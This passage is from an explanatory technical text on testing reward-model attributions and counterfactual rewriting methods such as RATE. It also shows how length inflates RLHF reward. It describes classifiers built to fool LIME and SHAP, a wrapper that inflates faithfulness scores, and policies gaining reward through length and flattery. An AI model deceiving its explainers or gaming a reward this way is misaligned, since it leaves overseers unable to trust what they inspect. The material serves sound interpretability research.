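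The results follow from how the tests work. When two of the three parts are kept, the sufficiency gap is the leave-one-out value of the missing part. Deletion leaves out the part with the smallest such value, so no other method can do better on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness removes the two top-ranked parts and scores the one left, so it favours the method that puts the part with the lowest standalone score last. That part is the flattery, at −0.5. A competent policy would rarely write flattery alone, so this result matters little for training. Both methods rank the answer first, so they tie when only the top-ranked part is tested.

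The same split appears in a real model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared five attribution methods on 100 inputs to an 800-million-parameter decision model. On a clinical triage task, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.455, while a Shapley variant called S1-SHAP reportedly had the best sufficiency. The sufficiency ranking is uncertain because the paper gives positive figures for two of the methods and then describes all three as negative. The triage model's probabilities were often so close to 0 or 1 that even a strong influence barely changed them, so the paper also measured changes in log-odds. Log-odds are a better guide for reward models, whose score gaps are already log-odds. LIME still came first, with 2.772 against 2.681 for S1-SHAP.

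Reward scores have no fixed range, and doubling all of them doubles both measures. A comprehensiveness of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the values for other attributions of the same reward model, including a random one.

### Randomising the model

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing an attribution method by replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers, for instance one layer at a time, and computing the attributions again. If the attributions hardly change, they can't have depended much on what the model had learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists guided backpropagation, a gradient method with altered rules, as one method that fails this test.

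The attention method from the previous section fails an easy version of this check, because the layer that produces the score comes after the attention layer that sets the shares. Filling the scoring layer with random numbers would make the scores meaningless and change the total to be shared out, but every token would keep the same share. Deletion would give new values, because it rescores every shortened text.

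The test is easy to pass, though. Shapley values and deletion both depend on the trained weights, so both would normally pass, yet they differ on whether the flattery or the list matters more.

### Planting a dependence and looking for it

The most direct test uses a model whose correct explanation is already known. One could edit the preference data so that any response containing "to be clear" wins, train a reward model on it, and confirm with matched pairs that the model rewards the phrase. One could then count how often each attribution method ranks the phrase first.

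Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did something similar with classifiers in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. In a dataset of 6,172 defendants from Florida, one of their classifiers labelled people as high or low risk based only on race. LIME and SHAP both identified race as the feature used. In one example, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero. This is an easy case because the classifier's output depends on a single column of a table.

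Faithfulness is harder to test on text. Sun and colleagues tested language models, not reward models, on questions the models could already answer, and added a passage that gave a different answer. One passage put the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. The answer "Ankara" must then have come from the passage, and "Newport" from the model's memory. A faithful attribution should let a reader tell these cases apart.

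They ran five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Besides integrated gradients, attention and token ablation (replacing one token at a time with padding), they tested their own method, MechLight, which finds the attention head that most favours the chosen answer over its rival and highlights the tokens that head attends to. They measured how far the five highest token scores reduced the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage, and even the best method left most of that uncertainty. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, ablation typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty and MechLight about 17%, while integrated gradients and attention removed about 9%. With two competing passages, MechLight removed about 25% and ablation 18%.

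Integrated gradients located the answer word in the passage fairly well, even though it was nearly useless for telling whether the model relied on the passage at all. Sun and colleagues scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the answer word, so a perfect score is 1 and third place counts as 0.33. With one conflicting passage, integrated gradients scored 0.310, close to MechLight's 0.345 and well above ablation's 0.175.

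Two of their other findings would matter for reward models if they carry over. Integrated gradients and attention had scored well on standard faithfulness tests, so good results on those tests don't guarantee that a method recovers a known dependence. In long inputs with two passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern. Compliments usually come at the start of a response, so such a bias could make flattery look more or less important than it is.

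### What goes wrong when the text is broken

Most of these methods need scores for texts that nobody would write. In Koo and colleagues' example sentence, "I like apples", working out what each word contributes means also scoring the sentence with "like" replaced by a mask symbol. As with prefixes, the reward model's training does little to ensure that it scores such texts sensibly.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. By this standard, masking can't give a faithful attribution for an ordinary reward model, however carefully one computes it. That seems a little strict to me for deletions in general, since removing an opening sentence often leaves a normal response,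 but it is about right for single tokens.

Suppose a reward model subtracts 1.5 points for ungrammatical text. Deleting "the" from a sentence then lowers the reward by 1.5 points, and the map marks "the" as one of the most valuable words in the response. Length causes a similar error. If every token adds 0.01 points, deleting a 60-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.6 points whatever the sentence contains. Deleting random stretches of the same length is a useful control for both errors. If those deletions lower the reward as much as deleting the top-ranked parts does, the attribution has not identified parts that matter more than random ones.

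In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that changing only a model's behaviour on cut-down text can greatly change a test result. They trained a detector to distinguish original texts from cut-down versions, and wrapped it around a classifier. The wrapper returned the classifier's normal prediction for original texts, but reported zero confidence in the predicted class when it detected a text without its highlighted words. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for the original reviews did not change. Random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 scored by LIME, the best method without the wrapper.

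Slack and colleagues used the same weakness to change the explanations. Their altered classifier still based its decisions on race for real records, but it used an irrelevant feature for records that looked like LIME's or SHAP's artificial variations. LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. The version built to fool LIME made the same decision as the original classifier on every real test record. The version built to fool SHAP did so on 91%, so its result is slightly weaker evidence that explanations can change while decisions stay the same.

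The experiment shows that two models can treat every real input identically and get opposite explanations. Nobody is likely to train a reward model to deceive LIME, but models can also come to differ by accident in how they handle the altered texts that LIME uses. One proposed remedy is to include masked texts in training. Hsia and colleagues object to a related remedy, retraining the model after removing features, because the retrained model is no longer the one that people wanted to explain. The objection also applies to a reward model that has already been used to train a policy.

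### Baselines and disagreements

The choice of baseline, meaning what replaces the missing text, can change both an attribution and its test result. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, S1-SHAP had a comprehensiveness of 0.664 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.598 when a mask symbol replaced the words. This change is modest, and much smaller than the one in the earlier example of the flattering opener. Repeating the calculation with several baselines shows whether the ranking stays the same.

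Changing the model can also change which method looks best. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10 percentage points, starting with the top-ranked ones, and measured how quickly performance fell. On Vicuna, a chat model, sampled Shapley values had better faithfulness scores than integrated gradients on both datasets (0.02 against 0.06, and 0.00 against 0.05, where lower is better). On RoBERTa, an older type of language model, integrated gradients were slightly better on both (0.00 against 0.01, and 0.09 against 0.11). The comparison used only 100 test inputs per dataset, so the small gaps on RoBERTa may be noise. Still, a good result on one model is weak evidence for using the same method on an untested reward model.

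### The impossibility theorem

Better baselines and more computing won't remove every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that a large class of attribution methods can do no better than guessing on some basic questions about a model.

The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate effects, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, in their standard forms, have both properties. Leave-one-out deletion isn't complete, since its contributions added up to 3.4 for a response that scored 3.0.

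The feature must also be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range in question. The possible models must include ones that behave in any given way near the input and follow simple, piecewise linear patterns elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this last condition.

Now suppose someone looks only at the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "slightly more praise would raise the score" and "slightly more praise would lower it". Let the *specificity* be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and the *sensitivity* the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

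specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1 without looking at the model.

A case with one feature shows why. Let z be the strength of the praise, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. One reward model gives a score of z. Another model's score rises to 1.5 at z = 0.5 and then falls linearly, reaching 1 at z = 1. Both scores rise by 1 between the baseline and the response, so any complete method gives the praise a contribution of 1 in both models. But increasing z to 1.1 raises the first score to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. The attribution correctly accounts for the total change from the baseline, but it doesn't show how slightly more praise would change the score.

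Text isn't continuous, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values, which would cover replacing one word with any of thousands of others. It doesn't directly cover parts that can only be present or absent, but the same difficulty appears there. The Shapley values in the three-part example were 0.17, 2.12 and 0.72. A reward model that simply added those three amounts, with no interactions, would have the same Shapley values. A policy that added the flattery to a response with an answer and a list would gain 0.17 in that model but 0.8 in the original example, so the gain can't be determined from the Shapley values alone.

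The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. They didn't test text, so we still don't know how badly these methods do on reward models.

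*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an arguably more troubling failure, because it occurs even with very simple functions. If even one group of features is correlated, contributions assigned to individual features can fail to represent the function, while contributions assigned to groups can represent it. The words of a compliment are strongly correlated, which is another reason to score the compliment as a whole.

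### Asking narrower questions

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that one can infer local behaviour from a complete and linear attribution, but methods that answer a specific question directly can still work. Gradients, for example, reliably detect sensitivity to a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then querying the model until one has the answer. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a sufficiently smooth model responds to small changes in ten pixels. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for every word in a long response.

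Many questions about reward models take far fewer forward passes to answer. It takes two to find out whether deleting the opening compliment changes the score of one response. Repeating this for 500 responses takes 1,000 passes and shows the average effect and roughly how much it varies.

Attributions can still help developers decide what to test. A developer could compute gradients for thousands of responses, collect the phrases that often get large contributions, and then delete those phrases from a fresh set of responses to test the prediction that the reward will change. This won't find biases that the gradients missed, but it avoids treating attributions as findings before they have been tested. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly traces many of the failures to choices that researchers left unstated, such as the baseline. It argues that an attribution fails when people use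 it to answer a question that the method wasn't designed for.

### Properties that no token carries

Even a faithful attribution can only divide the score among the tokens in the input, and some of what people most want to know about a reward model can't be attributed to any of those tokens.

Length is the simplest case. A preference for a particular length is even harder to see than the constant bonus per token in the previous section. If a reward model favours responses of about 300 tokens, the same sentence could contribute positively in a response of 250 tokens and negatively in one of 400.

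Token attributions can partly capture layout, because list numbers, asterisks and line breaks are tokens. But a list is a pattern across several lines. Deleting the "2." from a three-item list makes the numbering jump from 1 to 3, and the drop in score may reflect that mistake. Measuring the list format's effect on the score requires removing all the markers together and turning the items into ordinary sentences, which also changes the wording.

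Token attributions can't show the effect of a missing caveat, because it has no tokens in the response. Suppose a response recommends a painkiller without giving the maximum dose, and adding that dose would raise its score by 1.5. Deleting parts of the response can't reveal this either. Comparing it with another response might, but only if the other response includes the maximum dose. Otherwise, someone has to think of the missing sentence, add it and score the response again.

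Whether a response is correct depends on how its words relate to the question and to the facts. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and "Canberra" gets a large contribution, the reward model may be rewarding the correct answer or any response that names a specific city, and the attribution map would look the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a similar limit in fact-checking, where highlighting the name "Rodney" doesn't show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence. One can replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" and see whether the score falls. One can also keep "Canberra" and change the question to ask for the capital of New Zealand, but the two scores then belong to different prompts, so a meaningful comparison needs a second answer to each question, such as "Wellington".

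## Rewriting a response to change one attribute

Tone, length and layout belong to a whole response, so measuring their effect on the reward means comparing whole responses. The easiest comparison uses responses that already exist. One labels each response in a dataset as flattering or not, averages the scores in each group and subtracts:

naive difference = average score with the attribute − average score without it

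The difference in average reward between responses with and without an attribute often misstates the attribute's effect, because responses that share one attribute usually share others too. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for flattery. In the dataset, 80% of the flattering responses are correct but only 50% of the others are, perhaps because a better chatbot wrote most of the flattering ones. The flattering responses average 1.6 points and the others 1.0, so flattery appears to be worth 0.6 points. A larger dataset with the same proportions would not remove this error.

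To isolate the effect of one attribute by comparing existing responses, one would have to match them on correctness, length, grammar, layout and anything else that affects the score, including things nobody thought to label. Reber and colleagues avoid making that list by having a language model rewrite each response to change that attribute, then comparing the two versions.

### The average effect

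The average effect compares two versions of every response that are identical except for the attribute, Y(1) with it and Y(0) without it:

average effect = E[r(x, Y(1)) − r(x, Y(0))]

E stands for the average over the dataset's prompts and responses. Real datasets contain only one version of each response, so someone has to construct the other.

Statisticians call responses that already have the attribute *treated* and the rest *untreated*, and we can average the effect over either group alone. Suppose 40 of 100 responses contain flattery, which raises their scores by 0.2 points on average (the effect on the treated), and adding flattery to the other 60 would raise theirs by 0.8 on average (the effect on the untreated). The average effect over all 100 is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. The two groups can differ because an attribute's effect depends on the rest of the response. In the earlier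 three-part example, a compliment raised the score by 0.8 in front of an answer and a list but lowered it by 0.5 by itself.

The effect on the untreated is the reward a policy that doesn't yet flatter would gain by starting, and the effect on the treated is the reward a flattering policy would lose by stopping. Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially for real reward models, so a study should state which one it reports.

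### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

The obvious way to get the missing version is to ask a language model to write it. Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o a response and told it to reverse one attribute, for example to make a negative review positive, and to change nothing else. With a *single rewrite*, one then compares the scores of the original and the new version.

When GPT-4o rewrites a response to change one attribute, it also changes other things. For instance, it corrects typos whatever the instruction was. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effects of the attribute and the corrections together.

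Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, adds a second step. The language model takes its own rewrite and changes the attribute back. The result has the same value of the attribute as the original, but it has also been through the rewriter, so its typos are gone too. RATE ignores the score of the original and compares the two rewritten texts:

- for a response that had the attribute: r(rewritten without it, then with it again) − r(rewritten without it)
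- for a response that lacked it: r(rewritten with it) − r(rewritten with it, then without it again)

Averaging the differences within each group gives the effects on the treated and the untreated. Averaging these two effects, weighted by group size, gives the average effect across both groups.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with an attribute that should not matter at all, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words in reviews that did. One of these began with a misspelt version of "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", and the reward model scored its three versions as follows:

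| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model strongly penalized vowels, while the double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

The extra step is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 at the prices Reber and colleagues paid.

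### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer under two assumptions. They divide a response's properties into the attribute W, the features Z that rewriting does not change (such as the topic), and the features ξ that it may change (such as spelling).

The first assumption is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o adds an attribute or removes it, the new ξ comes from the same probability distribution. The side effects can still vary from text to text.

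They also assume that these features add to the reward without interacting with the rest:

r = a(W, Z) + b(ξ)

Take a response that has the attribute. After the first rewrite, its score is a(0, Z) + b(ξ₁), and after the second it is a(1, Z) + b(ξ₂). Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, b(ξ₁) and b(ξ₂) have the same average, and the expected difference is

a(1, Z) − a(0, Z)

This is exactly the effect of the attribute on the original response, because the original's b(ξ) would have been the same in both ideal versions. If the responses are also an independent random sample and the rewards are bounded, the estimates are correct on average, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

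The theorem does not establish whether a particular rewriter meets these conditions. Reber and colleagues present it only as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in some circumstances.

The published samples show the method both working and failing. In one, the original response asked the user to explain what "task rabbit" meant. Told to make this more positive, GPT-4o explained the service instead. The score rose by 0.031, from 0.077 to 0.108, on a scale where most of the sampled scores were between 0.04 and 0.11. But GPT-4o kept the explanation when it made the text negative again, and that version scored 0.094. The double rewrite therefore puts the effect of a positive tone at 0.014, less than half of the 0.031 from the single rewrite.

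Another response listed what a criminal justice degree is *able* to do for a student. GPT-4o made this negative by changing *able* to *unable*. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. The double rewrite gives an effect of 0.070, but the negative version is also false, or at least much less useful. This side effect occurs only when the response is made negative, so it doesn't cancel, and the method counts a penalty for being wrong as a preference for positive sentiment.

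The additivity assumption can fail too. Suppose a compliment adds 0.5 points to the reward of a polished response but only 0.1 to one full of typos. Both texts that RATE compares are polished, so its estimate would be 0.5 even if every original response was full of typos. This may not matter much for training, since policies usually write polished prose, but it matters more when explaining how a reward model scored text written by people.

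A subtler problem arises if the second rewrite polishes the text further. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 and the extra polish adds 0.2 to the reward. For treated responses, the twice-rewritten text has the attribute, so the estimate rises to 0.7. For untreated responses, the twice-rewritten text lacks it, so the estimate falls to 0.3. These errors cancel in the average effect if the two groups are the same size, but not in a study that starts only from untreated responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE in this one-sided way, always adding the feature first and then removing it.

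### Tests with known answers

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed cases where they could be fairly sure of the true effect. They altered real datasets to link the attribute with something else, strengthened the link in steps, and checked whether the estimates changed.

The main test was a larger version of the vowel example. As the share of words with added typos rose in reviews that started with a vowel, the naive difference and the single rewrite gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel. The double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

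Another test used DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, as the reward model and measured the effect of length on its scores. Length should not affect a classifier that only judges whether a review is positive. About 9,000 film reviews were resampled to strengthen the link between length and sentiment, so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100% while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The naive difference between long and short reviews changed a great deal as the link grew stronger. Single and double rewrites both gave estimates near zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

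The single rewrite probably did well here because the long and short groups were equal in size. If rewriting raises every score by the same amount, the shift lowers the estimate for one group and raises it for the other, and the errors cancel. They don't cancel when the rewriter changes different things in the two groups, as happened when only one group had typos.

In an appendix, Reber and colleagues describe a further test with a real reward model, ArmoRM, and an attribute that should raise the reward, helpfulness. They measured its effect across 5,148 responses while increasing the share of complex responses among the helpful ones and of simple responses among the unhelpful ones. The naive estimate rose as the link between helpfulness and complexity grew stronger. Both rewriting methods gave fairly constant estimates, and those from the double rewrite varied less.

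These tests are good evidence that double rewriting removes links that happen to exist in a dataset, but weaker evidence about how it handles the rewriter's own errors. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever direction it rewrites in, so the typo test satisfies the first assumption almost by design. No test included an error that occurs in only one direction, like the change from "able" to "unable".

On leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller effects for sentiment.

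### Edits that reverse a preference

RATE estimates an average over many responses, whereas Jiang and colleagues use rewriting to explain why a reward model scored one particular response, y₊, higher than another, y₋. As in the earlier example about school exams, counterfactuals are edits that reverse the preference, and semifactuals are edits that leave it unchanged.

They used 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, clarity, assertiveness and verbosity. To compile the list, they asked GPT-4o what might explain the reward models' preferences, grouped similar answers and compared the result with lists that other researchers had published.

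GPT-4o then made the edits in two steps. It first picked out the words in a response relevant to each attribute. Then, in a separate prompt for each attribute, it rewrote the response around those words, making y₊ worse or y₋ better. Each comparison therefore produced 30 edited responses.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. They compared it with random edits by GPT-4o and, on two datasets, with Polyjuice, an older editing system built on GPT-2. The table gives the share of comparisons for which each method found at least one counterfactual, or at least one semifactual, for both responses.

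| Dataset | Method | Counterfactuals | Semifactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | Attribute edits | 69% | 90% |
| | Random edits | 22% | 86% |
| | Polyjuice | 26% | 89% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | Attribute edits | 80% | 74% |
| | Random edits | 21% | 81% |
| | Polyjuice | 13% | 87% |
| HelpSteer2 | Attribute edits | 33% | 84% |
| | Random edits | 4% | 54% |

The attribute edits produced far more counterfactuals than the other methods, but they had an advantage because their instructions specified which response GPT-4o should improve and which it should make worse. The other methods had no such guidance. Even so, two thirds of the HelpSteer2 comparisons lacked a counterfactual for at least one of the responses. Those responses were much longer, so a local edit may have had less effect.

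A more serious problem for explanation is that GPT-4o was instructed both to change the given attribute and to make the response better or worse overall than its rival. The instruction also included both scores. An edit labelled "verbosity" could therefore have lowered the quality of the response in other ways, and the method has no second rewrite to correct for this. Whether an edit flips a preference also depends on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers a response's score by 0.6 points reverses a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 0.7, even if the reward model gives the attribute equal weight in both cases.

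The main tests used three small, old reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. Two of the three scored a response that withheld private information about a phone number above one that tried to find its owner. In one model, five edits to the withholding response reversed this ranking, including edits that made it less polite or less assertive. In the other, only the edits concerning sensitivity and informativeness did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same ranking. That is reasonable, though a smaller initial gap between the two scores in the first model would have produced a similar pattern.

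The method's most convincing result came from following up an odd local explanation. When GPT-4o made one response less appropriate by adding "the hell" to it, one of the small reward models and a stronger one with 8 billion parameters raised its score. To measure how common this was, Jiang and colleagues collected 110 similar cases, in which a reply like "What do you mean?" had gained the same phrase. The three small models preferred the rude version in 51% to 75% of cases, and two models with 8 billion parameters preferred it in 30% and 15%.

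*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) applied a version of the method to three larger reward models. GPT-4o chose three of the predefined attributes to explain each of 300 preferences. An attribute passed if strengthening it in the lower-scoring response raised the reward and weakening it in the higher-scoring response lowered the reward. Only 19% to 23% passed, depending on the reward model. When GPT-4o instead described the relevant behaviour in its own words, 35% to 38% of its descriptions passed. Some attributes may have failed because they didn't distinguish the two responses, but the gap suggests that labels as broad as "clarity" often miss what the reward model responded to.

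### Writing the instruction

"More helpful" can mean friendlier, more detailed or more accurate, and each may affect the reward differently. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that, for language models in general, the question of a change's effect has no single answer if the effect depends on how the change is worded. To address this, a researcher can define the change more narrowly, show that several wordings give the same result, or establish that an average over the wordings is meaningful.

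A narrow definition of an attribute helps only if the instructions for increasing and decreasing it are opposites. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a response vaguer by mentioning a wider range of topics without much detail, and to make it less vague by going into depth on the most relevant topic. The two versions therefore differ in content as well as vagueness, and people may prefer the specific version because it contains more useful facts on the topic they asked about.

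Small changes to an instruction can also change the results substantially. Jiang and colleagues removed the sentence that told GPT-4o to edit around the words it had picked out. On the helpful dataset, the share of comparisons with semifactuals for both responses fell from 74% to 13%, because the edits became larger and nearly always reversed the preference for at least one response. With a stricter sentence that allowed changes only at those words, the share was 79%, but fewer comparisons had counterfactuals.

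A useful instruction states what must stay the same. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models as judges, asks its rewriter to shorten a text by cutting only redundancy and filler, to keep every fact, number, name and claim, and to add nothing. Some changes, such as removing bullet points or swapping one phrase for another, don't need a language model. A short program can make them the same way every time.

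*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses five wordings for each type of rewrite to avoid depending on a single prompt. Using several language models as rewriters is a good idea for the same reason. Double rewriting can cancel the effect of GPT-4o's typo fixes, but not the effect of its particular style of flattery, which appears in only one of the two texts. If a reward model scores GPT-4o's compliments highly and another rewriter's poorly, the result applies to a style of flattery rather than to flattery in general. He et al. took a small step towards using several rewriters by making the edits for training their system with one OpenAI model and the edits for testing it with another.

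Some responses don't suit the attribute being changed. When Reber and colleagues asked for a more negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". They therefore read samples and used only datasets where the attribute made sense. They also found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, so they instructed it not to.

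### Checking what else changed

Reading the pairs is the simplest check, and it reveals faults that no score would. In one of Reber and colleagues' reviews, the reviewer said they had kindly given a film 2 instead of 1 because it was the worst film. In the positive version, the reviewer still gave it 2 instead of 1 but called it the best film. A reward model might score the positive version lower because it contradicts itself.

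Reading the pairs also helps to catch mistakes in the procedure. The appendix by Bharadwaj and colleagues prints the same instruction for removing list structure as for removing agreeable language. If they had used that instruction to remove lists, both versions would have kept their lists, and the reward models would probably not have preferred the structured one in 89.5% of pairs. This is most likely a printing error, but only reading the pairs could confirm it.

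Automatic checks can cover more pairs. *VoirDire* accepts a rewrite only if it meets limits on length and on how many words it shares with the original. For a test of flattery, one could reject pairs whose lengths differ by more than a few per cent, or ask a second language model to list facts that appear in only one version.

One can also change the attribute, change it back, and compare the scores before and after. If the rewriter changed nothing else, the scores would return to their original values. Reber and colleagues did this with sentiment on the HH-RLHF dataset, and the distribution of scores clearly shifted, so the rewrites had side effects. A return to the original scores wouldn't prove that there were none, because the second rewrite removes an error like "unable".

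A *placebo edit* measures the side effects of rewriting. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies whether a language model answers questions better because the text it reads contains the correct answer. It measures the effect of masking the answer and subtracts the effect of masking an unrelated passage of the same size. For a reward model, the placebo could be a rewrite that rewords the response without adding flattery. If the flattering rewrite raises the score by 0.6 and the neutral one by 0.4, the flattery itself accounts for about 0.2.

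### Skew and miscalibration rates

Bharadwaj and colleagues use the skew and miscalibration rates introduced earlier to compare a reward model's choices with people's. For pair i, let Δᵢ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. Let mᵢ be 1 if Δᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human judges prefer the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

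skew rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Suppose a reward model and a human panel compare ten flattering responses with plain versions of them:

| | People prefer flattering | People prefer plain |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers flattering | 3 | 4 |
| Model prefers plain | 1 | 2 |

The model prefers the flattering version in 7 pairs, so its skew rate is 70%. People prefer it in 4 pairs, so the human skew rate is 40%. Only the model prefers it in 4 pairs and only people prefer it in 1, so they disagree on 5 pairs and the miscalibration rate is 50%. Given these skew rates, the miscalibration rate could not have been lower than 30%, the difference between them.

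A reward model's skew rate, the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the edited attribute, should match the human rate rather than 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 20.9%, so the models favored jargon far more often than people did.

Neither rate reflects the size of the difference. If flattery raises the score by 0.1 points in nine pairs and lowers it by 3 in the tenth, the skew rate is 90% but the average effect is −0.21. The skew rate therefore suits best-of-n selection better than reinforcement learning, which requires the average effect and ideally the full spread of differences.

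The human labels also need scrutiny. For four of the five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Three people judged each pair, and they could answer "tie" but had to justify their choice. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required technical knowledge, so the judges for that feature were better informed but not independent of the study.

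The agreement score excludes ties and three-way splits, and counts a pair as 1 if all three judges agreed and as 2/3 if two did. Three coin tosses would average 75% on this scale, or somewhat less if "tie" is also an option. The vagueness pairs scored 85.7%, but the sycophancy pairs scored 74.1% and the length pairs 71.9%, so the judges agreed on those two features little more than they would by chance. Any reward model, however good, would have a miscalibration rate of about 50% when compared with random labels, so part of the measured disagreement between reward models and judges on length and sycophancy is probably noise in the human judgements. This noise affects the human skew rate less, because that rate averages over the pairs. More judges per pair would make both rates more reliable.

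### Training on rewritten pairs

Rewritten pairs can also be used to train more robust reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which trains a reward model on responses that a language model has made better or worse in one respect. It also trains on pairs of answers to an unrelated question, which count as ties. This training raised one scalar reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench test from 79.1% to 85.5%. The approach has since become common enough that *BiasReducer* (2026) uses fine-tuning on attribute-specific pairs as a baseline.

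## Measuring the effect of length

The effect of length is hard to isolate because a longer answer usually contains more information. If a reward model scores the longer answer higher, the cause may be the extra words or the extra facts. Researchers noticed early on that policies write longer answers after RLHF, but mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the reward that a policy gains in training comes from longer outputs.

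### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and policies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by readers' votes. RLCD contains dialogues with pairs of replies written by a language model, which was given an instruction meant to make one reply in each pair worse.

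One study sorted outputs from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. If training only moved the policy from short outputs to long ones, the overall average would rise while the average in each bin stayed the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
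| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bins | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain within bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain disappeared when outputs of similar length were compared. More of the gain remained on Stack, probably in part because its outputs were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks because few length bins contained outputs from both policies. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, but the share of the gain that remained on WebGPT rose to only 15%.

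They also trained policies without any reward model, using a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models, used in place of human raters, then compared each policy's outputs with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
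| Trained with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

These judges may favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to make its answers more descriptive to lengthen them. Even so, three learned reward models did no better by this measure than a reward based only on token count.

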